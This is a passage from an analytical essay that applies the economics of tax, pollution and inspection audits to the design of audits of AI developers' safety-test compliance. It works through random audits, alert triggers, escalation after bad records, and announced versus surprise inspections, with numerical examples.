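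Border did not expect refunds to become law. According to Caltech, he doubted that it was fair to reward some honest taxpayers by lottery, or that lawmakers would pay people for doing their duty. A similar reward may be easier to introduce for company audits, because a regulator that charges for audits could waive the fee when it finds nothing.

Kattwinkel and Preusser also show that a fixed cutoff with guaranteed audits is efficient in this setting only if the collector takes everything up to a set amount and nothing beyond it, as a lender does. Any other efficient scheme involves some randomness. Mookherjee and Png (1989) studied taxpayers who dislike risk. Andreoni and colleagues report that many of the 1989 paper's findings resemble Border and Sobel's, but that in one example with three possible incomes, the best audit probability does not fall steadily as reported income rises. An auditor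 therefore cannot assume that the most extreme report always deserves the most scrutiny.

A report is suspicious if a liar would gain by making it. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, consider claims for benefits, where liars exaggerate what they are owed. In one of their examples, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and an audit of a false high claim brings a penalty of 4. Auditing slightly more than one high claim in four keeps everyone honest, and low claims need no audits. They also find that, under their assumptions, an office gains nothing by waiting to see how many claims of each kind it receives before setting its audit probabilities.

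An AI auditor could use the same idea wherever a developer's report decides what the developer has to do. Suppose that only models above a certain capability level need an expensive safety test, and that developers assess the level themselves. Of 100 developers, 60 have models below the line, and the other 40 would each gain 10 by falsely claiming to be exempt. The auditor can ignore developers who admit to being above the line and audit a quarter of the exemption claims. If the 40 report honestly, that takes 15 deep audits and deters just as well as auditing a quarter of all developers, which takes 25.

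A tax auditor can use a low reported income as a trigger, because a taxpayer has to report one to gain from evasion. A form on which every developer ticks the same boxes provides no such trigger, since a developer that skipped a test and one that ran it both report that they ran it. The auditor then needs evidence from some other source.

### Alarms that go off by mistake

Evidence from other sources is rarely clear. Avenhaus and Okada consider an inspectee who may divert material from a stock, perhaps a little at a time, while the inspector sees only noisy measurements. The inspector first announces a statistical test that specifies which measurements will raise an alarm, and the inspectee then decides whether to comply. A more sensitive test catches more diversions but also raises more false alarms, which harm both sides.

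In this model the alarm is itself the accusation, with no deep audit to follow. With g for the gain and L for the penalty as before, let k be the cost of a false alarm to a compliant inspectee. Complying now costs kf on average, so violating stops paying when the hit rate reaches

h = (g + kf) / (g + L).

False alarms therefore do harm directly and also make compliance less attractive, so the test has to catch a larger share of violators to compensate. With g = 10, L = 40 and k = 5, the hit rate must be at least 0.2 + 0.1f.

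How many false alarms the inspector must accept to reach this rate depends on how far a violation stands out from the noise. Suppose the measurement errors follow a normal distribution. If a violation shifts the measurement by one standard deviation, the typical size of an error, a test just sensitive enough to deter violations gives false alarms for 3.4% of compliant inspectees. If the shift is two standard deviations, this falls to 0.2%. The inspector has no reason to make the test more sensitive, since compliance is already assured and more false alarms would hurt both sides.

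Avenhaus and Okada also considered how long to wait before raising an alarm. If neither side cares when the alarm comes, the inspector can wait until the last measurement and use all the evidence. If delay matters, the inspector can judge a test by the average time it takes to catch a violator, which should be short, and the average time before a false alarm when the inspected party complies, which should be long.

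### Auditing half of the alerts

An AI auditor can follow an alarm with a deep audit, which separates real violations from false alarms. A false alarm then wastes an audit but does not lead to a conviction. The trigger might be an automated comparison of a company's computing use with the training runs it has declared. In the running example, the trigger fires in each period with probability h = 0.5 for a violator and f = 0.05 for a compliant developer.

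If the auditor follows up half of all alerts, chosen by lottery, a violator faces a deep audit with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This meets the deterrence threshold, so a developer no longer has an expected gain from violating. A compliant developer faces a deep audit with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 per period, compared with 0.25 under purely random inspection. For 100 compliant developers, the expected number of deep audits per period falls from 25 to 2.5.

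In general, the auditor has to follow up a share p*/h of the alerts, and a compliant developer then faces p* × f/h deep audits per period. The saving therefore depends only on the ratio f/h. The trigger can deter only if the hit rate h is at least p*.

| Hit rate h | False-alarm rate f | Share of alerts to audit | Deep audits per compliant developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
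| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.083 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | cannot deter | – |

The second trigger catches nearly every violator but requires more than three times as many audits as the first, because it often fires by mistake. The fourth fires equally often for violators and compliant developers, so using it is equivalent to auditing at random. The trigger in the last row is twenty times as likely to fire for a violator as for a compliant developer, which would make it very useful to an investigator. But it misses four violators out of five, so developers still gain by violating even if the auditor follows up every alert.

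A good trigger is particularly useful against developers with little to lose. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) shows that a single audit rate deters only developers who would lose enough if caught, and that the best such rate usually leaves the rest undeterred because deterring them would take too many audits. If a small company in the running example would lose only 15 on top of its gain, its threshold is 10 / (0.8 × 25) = 0.5. Deterring 100 such companies at random would take 50 deep audits per period, while auditing every alert from the trigger in the first row would take 5.

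Tax data suggest that real warning signs can be highly informative. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) used to run intensive audits on a random sample of returns, and chose most of its other audits with the help of a secret score for each return. Andreoni and colleagues report that a random audit in the 1988 programme found an average of $289 in unpaid tax, while an ordinary audit led to more than $5,500 in additional assessments. The comparison is rough, and it measures money recovered rather than evasion deterred, which can differ widely, as the cutoff example shows. Still, a ratio of about nineteen to one would be hard to explain if the IRS's warning signs carried no information.

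### Too many alerts at once

An auditor who averages 2.5 deep audits per period may need more than three teams, because some periods bring more alarms than others. Yim (2009), in *Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees*, observes that models of auditing tend to ignore such practical details, and studies the smallest budget that lets an inspector keep a promised audit probability when audits depend on red flags. In the running example, with 100 compliant developers whose false alarms are independent, five teams are enough in 96% of periods. Five would not be enough if one faulty software update set off many alarms together.

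A greater danger is that many developers might violate the rules together. In *A Model of Tax Compliance with Budget-Constrained Auditors*, Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde (1984) analyze a tax office that can audit only one of two taxpayers. If both taxpayers report a low income, each makes an audit of the other less likely, an effect the paper calls congestion. Under some audit policies and moderate fines, congestion makes two outcomes stable: both taxpayers tell the truth, or both report a low income whenever they have a high one.

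The same can happen to an auditor with five teams. While everyone complies, about five alerts arrive per period, so the auditor can follow up an alert about a lone violator. If all 100 developers violate, 50 alerts arrive and the auditor can follow up only one in ten. Each violator then faces a deep audit with probability 0.05 and makes an average profit of 8, so none has a reason to stop. Ruling this out would take enough capacity for 25 deep audits, as many as random inspection uses. Triggers would still save money because most of that capacity would stay idle, but the auditor would have to be able to call on it. Outside specialists on retainer might provide it, if enough of them exist.

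### A signal the violator cannot alter

The tenfold saving depends on the hit rate, h, staying at 0.5 whatever the violator does. If a developer learns how the computing check works and spreads a hidden training run over several months, the hit rate might fall to 0.25. An auditor who still followed up half of the alerts would audit violators with probability 0.125, and a violation would earn 5 on average. The auditor could restore deterrence by following up every alert, but if the hit rate fell below 0.25, this trigger would no longer deter violations on its own. That is the main reason to keep a minimum rate of random audits.

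In the tax models, the inspectee writes the report. The report doesn't need to be honest, because the audit probabilities already allow for every lie the taxpayer might tell. But the models do assume that evasion always shows up on the return as a lower reported income. For an AI auditor, the nearest equivalents are records that a developer cannot falsify alone, such as a cloud provider's bills or a chip supplier's delivery records. Staff complaints are harder to classify, since a company can't write them but may be able to discourage them.

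The calculation also assumes that the auditor commits to auditing after an alert, even though every alert is a false alarm once everyone complies. Graetz and colleagues dropped this assumption for the IRS, which decides whom to audit after the returns arrive. Triggers make the commitment easier to keep, because the auditor in the running example carries out 2.5 fruitless deep audits per period instead of 25.

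## The case for escalating scrutiny after a bad record

An auditor that distrusts current warning signs can still use the results of its own past audits. These may help predict who will offend again, in which case a bad record is just another trigger. In economists' models where all inspectees are alike, a past violation doesn't help predict future ones, but treating past violators differently can still sometimes deter more violations with the same number of audits.

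Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, trace the idea to a 1982 tax scheme by Landsberger and Meilijson. The tax office audits people at either a low or a high rate. It moves anyone it finds honest to the low rate and anyone it finds cheating to the high rate. Taxpayers who care about the future will cheat while their rate is low. Once it is high, they report honestly, because an audit that finds them honest returns them to the low rate.

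### Three groups of taxpayers

Greenberg, in *Avoiding tax avoidance* (1984), added a group that nobody can leave.

| | Chance of an audit | If the audit finds honesty | If the audit finds cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | fairly high | stay | move to Group 2 |
| Group 2 | low | move to Group 1 | move to Group 3 |
| Group 3 | certain | stay | stay |

People in Group 1 cheat because the worst that can follow is a move to Group 2. They are honest in Group 2 because cheating there risks a move to Group 3, where constant audits would stop them from ever cheating profitably again. Group 3 therefore stays empty. The office audits Group 2 rarely because every audit there finds an honest person and sends them back to Group 1, where they cheat. Rare audits keep most people in Group 2, and therefore honest, for a long time.

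How rarely an inspector can audit developers depends on how much the developers care about the future. The discount factor, δ, measures this as the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. It can reflect impatience or a chance that the relationship ends before then. For example, a developer with a 10% chance of closing down each period has a δ of at most 0.9.

Suppose an auditor applies Greenberg's scheme to the 100 developers of the running example. It audits developers in Group 1 with probability 0.5, and the only penalty for a violation it finds there is a move to Group 2. With δ = 0.99, an audit probability of 0.062 is enough to deter violations in Group 2. The fine alone would not deter them, because a violation still earns 7.5 on average after the fine. But there is also a 5% chance that an audit finds the violation and the developer loses its future in Group 1, which is worth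 about 150. The expected loss is therefore about 7.5, which cancels the gain.

| Discount factor | Audit probability in Group 2 | Developers violating | Deep audits per period | Violators if the same audits went to a fixed set of developers at 0.25 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.147 | 27 | 24.2 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 0.062 | 13 | 12.1 | 52 |
| 0.999 | 0.0215 | 5 | 4.6 | 82 |

With very patient developers, the scheme does far better than a constant audit rate. Greenberg showed that if developers are patient enough, the office can make the violation rate as low as it likes on any budget. At δ = 0.9, however, this version does much worse than auditing nearly everyone at the ordinary deterrence threshold.

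Greenberg's scheme also requires audits that never produce false accusations. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, point out that if compliant firms sometimes fail an inspection, every firm eventually ends up in the group that firms cannot leave. In the middle row, a false accusation in 2% of audits would send an honest developer to Group 3 about once every nine periods, and each developer sent there would then need a deep audit every period.

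### Two groups of polluters

Harrington built his 1988 model of environmental enforcement to explain why American firms seemed to obey pollution rules most of the time, although inspections were rare and fines were small or absent. Regulators often could not raise fines because many states capped them, for example at $5,000 a day. Harrington asked how much compliance a regulator could get when both fines and inspections were limited.

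The model divides firms into a lenient group and a strict group. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict group, where inspections are more frequent and fines higher. A firm found compliant in the strict group moves back with some probability. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that the cheapest version charges no fine in the lenient group and the maximum fine in the strict one.

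A firm complies in both groups if compliance is cheap enough and violates in both if it is expensive enough. At costs in between, it violates in the lenient group and complies in the strict one. Firms in the strict group comply even when the expected fine is smaller than the cost of complying, and Harrington called this extra deterrence "leverage".

In the running example, suppose the auditor audits the lenient group with probability 0.05 and the strict group with probability 0.16, and releases a developer from the strict group after one clean audit. A developer in the strict group gains 10 − 40 × 0.16 = 3.6 on average from a violation, so the fine alone doesn't deter violations. But a compliant developer is released with probability 0.16, while a violator is released only if they are audited and the audit misses the violation, which happens with probability 0.032. Compliance therefore raises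 the chance of release by 0.128.

Release is valuable because the developer can violate in the lenient group. Let D be the difference in value between being in the lenient group and being in the strict one. The lenient group is worth 10 more this period. It also affects the next period, since a developer who starts in the lenient group will still be there with probability 0.96, while one who starts in the strict group will have got there with probability 0.16. The difference between those probabilities is 0.8, so

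D = 10 + 0.8δD = 10 / (1 − 0.8δ).

Complying in the strict group is worth 0.128 × δ × D, and the developer complies if this is at least 3.6.

| Discount factor | D | Value of the better chance of release | Complies in the strict group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | no |
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 1.1 | no |
| 0.8 | 27.8 | 2.8 | no |
| 0.9 | 35.7 | 4.1 | yes |
| 0.99 | 48.1 | 6.1 | yes |

The switch happens at δ = 0.865. Above that value, about 20 of 100 developers are in the strict group at any time and comply, while the other 80 violate.

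That takes 7.2 deep audits per period. The auditor could get the same result with only 5 by picking 20 developers permanently and auditing each with probability 0.25. Leverage lowers the audit rate in the strict group, but the auditor also has to audit the lenient group to find replacements for the developers it releases.

Harrington proposes releasing developers from the strict group slowly, so that fewer replacements are needed. Friesen instead proposes moving firms into the strict group by lottery, without inspecting them first. The lenient group then needs no audits, and firms still have to pass an inspection to leave the strict group. The table shows the fewest deep audits per period that keep 20 of the 100 developers compliant.

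| Rule | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Same 20 developers always, at 0.25 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Harrington: entry after a violation | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Friesen: entry by lottery | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Friesen's rule, the cheapest, ignores bad records when moving firms into the strict group and uses only good records to move them out. It becomes infeasible if the regulator wants high compliance or if compliance is expensive relative to the fine. If the goal is full compliance, neither rule is better than a constant audit rate. In these models, a firm that complies in both groups has no reason to fear the strict one, so the audit rate in the lenient group would itself have to meet the ordinary threshold, here 0.25.

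### One inspector, two inspectees

Solan and Zhao looked for the best rule when the inspector can use the whole history instead of sorting inspectees into two or three groups. Their inspector can visit only one of two inspectees in each period. An undetected violation gains 1, a detected one loses c, and inspections never miss. If c is 0.7, an inspectee who ignores the future complies only if the chance of inspection is at least 1/1.7, or about 0.59, and the inspector can't visit both inspectees that often.

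The inspector also cannot stop both inspectees from ever violating. At the start, at least one of them has a 0.5 or lower chance of being inspected, so a violation earns it at least 0.15 on average. The worst punishment available is inspection in every later period, which does no harm to an inspectee that complies from then on. The inspector therefore needs a reward to take away, and the only reward in the model is permission to violate later.

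Under the optimal rule, the inspector defers these rewards and grants them gradually. Solan and Zhao describe the opening phase as a "war of tokens", where an inspectee's tokens represent the violations it can expect to get away with in future. Both inspectees start with 0.18 tokens and an equal chance of inspection. If the inspector visits the first inspectee and finds compliance, that inspectee's tokens rise to 0.33 and the other's fall to 0.08. The first inspectee now has more to lose, so a lower chance of inspection, about 0.46, is enough to keep it compliant. After two more visits in a row, it has 0.75 tokens and the other has zero.

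At that point the war ends. The inspectee without tokens is inspected with probability 0.59 in every period, and complies. The winner is inspected with the remaining probability of 0.41 until its next inspection. It then repeats a cycle of complying for a fixed number of periods and violating in the next, when it is not inspected. Any inspectee found violating when it should be complying is inspected in every period from then on.

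With δ = 0.9, the expected number of violations is 0.36, with later ones discounted. It is 7.46 under the best scheme with Greenberg's three groups, and 10 if the inspector guards one inspectee and ignores the other. Using only a few broad categories can therefore allow many more violations. But the rule is hard to defend in public, since an inspectee loses tokens just because the inspector went elsewhere. The rule can do this because only what follows an inspection affects the choice to comply. The solution also assumes exactly two inspectees with the same gains and patience.

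### What people did in the laboratory

Under these rules, an inspectee has the difficult task of valuing a place in a group several periods ahead. Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, tested Harrington's and Friesen's rules against random audits in an experiment. They found a trade-off between raising compliance and reducing inspections. Friesen's rule needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. In their test closest to Cason and Gangadharan's main one, subjects complied 12% of the time in the lenient group and 75% in the strict group.

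Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students make 61 decisions each. The lenient group had a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the strict group had a 50% chance and a fine of 300. The students did not know when a sequence of periods would end, because it had a 90% chance of continuing after each one. The experimenters varied the cost of compliance and the chance that a clean inspection would lead to release from the strict group.

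In the most revealing case, complying cost 200 but the expected fine in the strict group was only 150, so students there had a reason to comply only if they could expect release. Theory predicted that everyone in the strict group would violate if a clean inspection led to release 10% of the time, and that nobody would if it led to release 90% of the time. The actual violation rates were 49% and 37%, or 47% and 29% among students with more practice.

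The prospect of release improved behaviour, but much less than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan could explain most of the gap by assuming that people make mistakes, and make fewer of them when mistakes are expensive. Risk aversion explained none of it. Harrington's cheapest scheme leaves firms barely preferring to comply, and according to the fitted model of mistakes, people in that position would comply only about half the time. An auditor should therefore give firms a stronger incentive than that scheme does, which uses up some of the savings.

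### American air pollution

Field evidence is harder to get, since regulators rarely know what uninspected firms did. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study by Helland, who found that American pulp and paper mills caught in a violation were then inspected more often for one or two quarters. Eckert found that inspecting Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly.

The most ambitious estimate comes from *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020). The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) treats plants differently depending on whether they are compliant, ordinary violators or "high priority violators", a label for serious or repeated offences. A plant has to resolve all its violations to lose the label. The working-paper version uses records of 107,705 plants from 2007 to 2013.

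| Status | Inspected in a given quarter | Average fine per quarter |
|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 |
| Ordinary violator | 23.4% | $610 |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 |

The study models each plant as deciding every quarter whether to invest in cleaner equipment. It uses the timing of these investments to estimate how burdensome plants find fines, inspections and the label, then simulates their choices under other rules. If all violators paid the same fine regardless of status, and total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. Without escalation, the EPA would have to collect 519% more in fines to keep damage constant.

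These large effects come from escalating penalties. The simulations changed the fines and removed the cost of the label but left the inspection rate for each status unchanged, so they support escalating audits only indirectly. Steeper escalation also seems to offer little further gain. In the working paper, doubling the fines for high priority violators cut pollution damage by less than 3%.

High compliance under weak penalties does not by itself prove leverage either. *Regulatory dealing* offers another explanation, in which the regulator overlooks violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others. Firms may also comply to protect their reputations, or because their managers are honest.

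### When the auditor does not know the gain

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that Harrington's result depends heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their costs. The worked example is indeed sensitive to differences between developers. With δ = 0.9, a developer who gains 10 from a violation complies in the strict group, but one who gains 12 does not.

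Differences between firms can also make escalation more valuable. In the working paper by Blundell and colleagues, removing the escalation of fines raised pollution damage by 21% when all plants were assumed to have the same costs, and by 167% when costs could differ. A plant that can fix a problem cheaply may do so while fines are low, and a plant with higher costs may wait until it faces the high-priority label. The regulator doesn't have to know in advance which plants have higher costs. So Raymond's objection counts against finely calculated audit rates more than against escalation itself.

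### Developers with no future to protect

The threat of future audits does little to deter a developer that expects to be sold, run out of money or leave the market. In the two-group example, violation becomes profitable in the strict group once the chance that the relationship ends exceeds 13.5% per period, even for a developer that is otherwise perfectly patient. In a period that everyone knows is the last, the threshold returns to 0.25. Cason and Gangadharan's experiment can't show how people behave in such a period, because its subjects never knew which period was the last.

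One reply is to have a bad result trigger audits of earlier periods. In laboratory work that Cason and Gangadharan describe, Alm and colleagues compared rules under which a caught tax evader was sure to be audited for either later or earlier years. Auditing later years worked less well, because people could cheat until caught and then report honestly for the two years they knew would be checked, whereas they could not change what they had reported in earlier years. A regulator usually can't measure last year's smoke, but an AI auditor could go back through training records if the developer had to keep them somewhere it could not alter them. Even then, a fine would work on a developer about to close only if it still had the money to pay.

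### When the first violation is the disaster

Record-based rules tolerate some violations by design. In the two-group example, 80 of 100 developers are violating at any moment, and even Solan and Zhao's optimal rule includes free periods. That may be acceptable for late paperwork, but not if a single violation could cause irreversible harm, because the auditor would have no earlier record to act on. Friesen suggests that regulators will want compliance close to 100% for toxic substances, and the two-group rules lose their advantage at full compliance.

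The EPA's rules partly address this problem by putting a plant straight into the high-priority group for certain serious violations, such as building without a required permit. An AI auditor could likewise escalate after small breaches that tend to come before large ones, if it knew which ones those were. It would then be using the record as a warning sign, which would sometimes be right and sometimes be a false alarm.

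Escalation can still reduce the number of audits without tolerating any violations if being in the strict group is unpleasant even for developers who comply. The two-group models leave this out, but it seems realistic. Blundell and colleagues estimate that the high-priority label costs an average plant as much as a fine of $10,900 per quarter, on top of actual fines and inspections. Suppose each deep audit costs a developer 5 in staff time and delay. A developer caught violating pays the usual penalty and then faces an audit every period, with a 10% chance that each clean audit ends the constant audits. With δ = 0.9, an audit probability of about 0.18 is enough to deter a first violation, compared with 0.25 without the threat of escalation. For 100 compliant developers, the auditor needs about 18 deep audits per period instead of 25. Every developer still faces random audits before it has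 any record.

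## The case for predictable inspections, and when surprise is better

Under most of the rules so far, the developer doesn't know when the next audit will come, but many real inspectors announce the date. US aviation rules require an aircraft to be inspected every 12 months, whereas American restaurants get hygiene inspections at random. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026), a study of US nursing homes, notes that even unannounced inspections often follow a predictable schedule. Economists have found conditions under which a known date works better than surprise, even though it seems to invite cheating until shortly before the inspection.

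### Inspecting to learn and inspecting to motivate

An inspector may want to learn something, or to keep the inspectee honest through the prospect of a visit. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) show in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* that these two aims call for different timing.

In this model, a firm's quality is either good or poor. Shocks reset it from time to time, and the new quality is more likely to be good if the firm is making more effort. Only an inspection reveals the quality, and the regulator publishes the result. There are no fines, but the firm earns more when the public thinks better of it.

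Suppose shocks arrive once a year on average, and a firm making full effort has a 50% chance of good quality after each one. Right after a good result, the regulator is certain that quality is good. Its confidence falls to 80% after six months and 68% after a year, and eventually settles at 50%. An inspection in the first week would teach the regulator almost nothing. If it only wants to learn, it should wait until it is uncertain enough for an inspection to be worth the cost. That takes the same time after every good result, so the best policy is a periodic review.

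Motivating the firm is different. Effort today pays off only if the quality it produces lasts until the next inspection, so the firm discounts that inspection both for interest, at rate r, and for the risk of another shock, at rate λ. If T is the time until the next inspection, the firm keeps making full effort as long as the average value of

e^(−(r + λ)T)

never falls below a threshold q, which is higher when effort is more expensive. In one of Varas and colleagues' examples, with time counted in years, r = 0.1, λ = 1 and q = 0.22.

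With known dates, the longest gap that keeps the firm working is ln(1/q) / (r + λ), or 16.5 months. With surprise visits at a constant rate, the regulator needs (r + λ)q / (1 − q) = 0.31 visits a year, or one every 39 months on average. Surprise takes far fewer visits because under a schedule the firm has barely enough reason to make an effort just after a visit, and far more than enough just before the next one. Under a constant rate, the chance of a visit tomorrow is always the same, so the firm always has exactly enough reason.

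A regulator with both aims should combine the two methods. After each inspection, it leaves the firm alone for a fixed period, because another inspection so soon would reveal little. When that period ends, it inspects some firms and moves the others to a second list. It then picks firms from that list at a constant rate, regardless of how long they have been waiting. The table applies this method to the same example.

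| Months without inspections | Share of firms inspected when they end | Average time between inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 39 months |
| 6 | 21% | 37 months |
| 12 | 57% | 29 months |
| 16.5 | all | 16.5 months |

The first row shows pure surprise and the last shows a pure schedule. A six-month break from inspections costs little extra, but after a twelve-month break the regulator must immediately inspect over half the firms, because firms would otherwise slacken during the break.

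If inspections are cheap, a regulator that wants information about quality will inspect so often that a predictable schedule is enough to keep firms working. If inspections or effort are expensive, the best policy makes the timing at least partly unpredictable. Surprise is also better when quality changes quickly, because a firm that knows the date can neglect its work for months and still look good on the day, which Varas and colleagues call "window dressing". They expect fines to make predictable schedules more attractive, since firms that face fines need less motivation from the timing of inspections.

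### How carelessness changes the value of time

A firm in that model can repair its quality before the inspector arrives, but *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (Ball and Knoepfle, 2023) considers neglect that leaves lasting evidence. An inspector supervises a worker whose project will end in a breakthrough or a breakdown. Diligent work makes breakthroughs more likely and breakdowns less likely, and the inspector dismisses the worker if an inspection reveals neglect. Predictable inspections are best if diligence mainly produces breakthroughs, and random inspections are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns.

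To see why, suppose an inspection reveals any earlier neglect, and compare two plans with the same average date. Under the first, the inspector comes after exactly a year. Under the second, the inspector tosses a coin to decide whether to come on the first day or after two years.

Suppose first that the job is to guard a plant. A careless guard has a 50% chance each year of a breakdown, which ends the job, and a careful guard has none. An inspector who always comes after one year therefore has a 50% chance of catching a careless guard still in the job. An inspector who tosses a coin between coming on the first day and coming after two years has a 62.5% chance, because the first-day visit is certain to catch a careless guard and the later one has a 25% chance.

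Now suppose the job is research, and a diligent researcher has a 50% chance each year of a breakthrough that ends the project. A lazy researcher never has a breakthrough, so both plans are still certain to catch a lazy researcher. But the inspector now saves the cost of a visit whenever a diligent researcher finishes first, which happens more often under the fixed date.

| | Visit after one year | Coin toss: first day or two years |
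|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a careless guard | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Average visits to a careful guard | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of catching a lazy researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Average visits to a diligent researcher | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Carelessness makes later punishment matter less to the guard, who may lose the job to a breakdown before an inspection happens. If that could happen next month, the guard has much more to fear from an inspection tomorrow than from one in two years, so a random date is worse for the guard than a certain date in between. Laziness makes later punishment matter more to the researcher, because the project takes longer and the researcher is still there when the punishment arrives.

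The coin toss would not work in practice, because a guard who got through the first day would know the next two years were safe. Visits at a constant rate avoid this problem, as do separate quarterly draws in the quota example.

Predictable and surprise inspections cost the same in this model if diligence affects neither when the project ends nor how it ends, and evidence of neglect never fades. The large saving from surprise in Varas and colleagues' example therefore depends on the firm's ability to fix problems before an inspection. Surprise also becomes better in Ball and Knoepfle's setting when the inspectee can recover quickly from past neglect.

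### When a missed inspection has to be visible

In both models the inspector must follow its plan. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) drops that assumption and lets the firm report its own breaches. Even a careful firm sometimes falls out of compliance. The firm knows when this happens, but the inspector can find out only from the firm's report or by paying for an inspection.

As in the basic game, an inspector facing careful and honest firms is tempted to skip its visits. It keeps inspecting only because firms that noticed a lapse would stop making an effort. A firm that knows the date notices a missed visit at once, but if dates are random, it can't be sure whether a quiet year is luck or the inspector is putting off visits. Achim and Knoepfle prove that an inspector in this position gains nothing from random dates. An inspector willing to choose by lottery must be equally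 content with every date the lottery could pick. It could therefore settle on one of those dates and be no worse off, and the firm would still have enough reason to comply.

In the best arrangement, the inspector visits at fixed intervals as long as the firm reports that it is complying. When the firm reports a breach, inspections stop, because the inspector already knows what it would find. The firm pays a lump sum and then a steady fine until it has fixed the problem, and then the inspection schedule restarts from the beginning.

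Suppose careful compliance costs the firm 1 a year, the interest rate is 10%, and the firm would rather close than accept a loss of more than 30. Shocks arrive once a year on average and leave a careful firm in breach one time in ten. The inspector then has to visit every 28 months. The steady fine is about 1.6 a year, and the lump sum for reporting a breach rises with the time since the last inspection: 1.0 after six months, 2.5 after a year and 9.2 after two years. If the lump sum did not rise, a firm in breach would keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the next visit.

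In the same example, an inspector that could commit to random inspections could deter false reports with surprise visits averaging one every 15 years. Hiding a breach would save the firm a fine of 1.2 a year, but a 7% annual risk of losing a further 17.8 would cancel that saving. An inspector that can't credibly make this commitment inspects about six times as often.

The case for fixed dates here depends on the firm being able to see whether the inspector came. It is not a reason to tell firms the date when someone else can verify that the inspector has kept to its lottery. The case also holds only if breaches last. If compliance changed from day to day, a scheduled inspection would reveal little about the months before it, and the inspector would have to come almost constantly.

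### Announced crackdowns

An inspector can also choose its targets arbitrarily and tell them in advance. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) ask why police sometimes concentrate on one group that is no more likely to offend than any other, and publicise this beforehand.

The simplest reason to make inspections predictable is that a limited number of audits can deter more developers when they are concentrated on known targets. In the running example, 20 deep audits per period deter nobody when spread evenly over 100 identical developers. If the audits are concentrated on 80 developers who know they are the targets, only the other 20 violate.

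The choice is less extreme when developers differ in how much they gain from a violation. Suppose half gain 10 and half gain 2, and the auditor cannot tell which are which. The threshold for those who gain 2 is 2 / (0.8 × 42), or about 0.06. With an average of 15.5 audits per period, the auditor has these options.

| Plan | Violators among 100 |
|---|---|
| Everyone at 0.155 | 50 |
| 62 developers at 0.25, the rest never audited | 38 |
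| 50 developers at 0.25, the other 50 at 0.06 | 25 |

Eeckhout and colleagues prove that an inspector who cannot tell people apart never needs more than two levels of scrutiny. The lower level can be above zero, and in this example ignoring the second group would be a mistake.

Crackdowns help only where compliance jumps once scrutiny passes a threshold that many inspectees share, and smaller increases have no effect. If each additional audit deterred less than the one before, spreading audits evenly would be best. Inspectees must also know which group they are in, since a secret crackdown would not change anyone's plans. And they must find it hard to switch groups. A driver can seldom avoid a main road easily, but a developer that heard of a crackdown in March might wait until April to skip its test.

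The theory comes with data from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders, where police announced speed checks on particular roads and rotated them. On the two main highways, drivers faced a 20% to 24% chance of a check when police had announced one and less than 2% otherwise. Announcements cut speeding by 5% to 19%, depending on the highway and the statistical method, so most speeding continued even though police had told drivers where and roughly when to expect a check.

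### Deterrence that outlasts a catch

Inspectees who don't know when an inspection will come or how likely it is may still learn from what happens to others. Paper mills, for example, committed fewer water pollution violations after the EPA fined other mills nearby. In *Residual Deterrence*, Dilmé and Garrett (2017) explain why such an effect might persist after a crackdown and then fade, even among inspectees who judge the risk correctly.

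Their explanation is that starting to inspect is expensive. A regulator has to hire specialists and study the industry, and if it stops inspecting, it must pay again to resume. When it catches an offender, other firms learn that it has paid this cost and is probably still inspecting, so fewer of them offend. As time passes without another catch, they increasingly suspect that it has stopped. Offending then rises to its usual level, which is high enough to make the regulator willing to start again.

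Suppose an auditor pays S = 3 to resume after a pause, on top of the usual cost of 1 per audit. To keep the arithmetic simple, let audits never miss a violation and let each catch be worth 10 to the auditor. With no start-up cost, the violation rate would be 0.1, as in the basic game. If the auditor values next period's payoffs at a fraction δ = 0.99 of this period's, the usual violation rate becomes

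(1 + (1 − δ)S) / (10 − δS) = 1.03 / 7.03 = 0.147.

The violation rate falls below its usual level after each catch and then climbs back. A higher start-up cost lengthens the lull after a catch but also raises the usual rate, so a long lull doesn't prove that the regulator is effective.

Publishing every audit, and not just every catch, can increase violations because developers would then know when the auditor had paused. When only catches are public, they can't tell whether the auditor has stopped or is still auditing and finding nothing. In the example, full disclosure would lead developers to violate at a rate of 0.1 after a period with an audit and 0.4 after a period without one, because only a rate that high would justify the cost of restarting audits. Dilmé and Garrett prove that full disclosure raises average offending if the regulator can inspect often enough.

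These results assume a regulator that wants to catch offenders. If it cares only about preventing offences, the same pattern can arise, since each catch leads to a period of good behaviour. But there is also a stable outcome in which the regulator never inspects and everyone offends, because a catch would not change anyone's behaviour.

### Preventing a rare, severe failure

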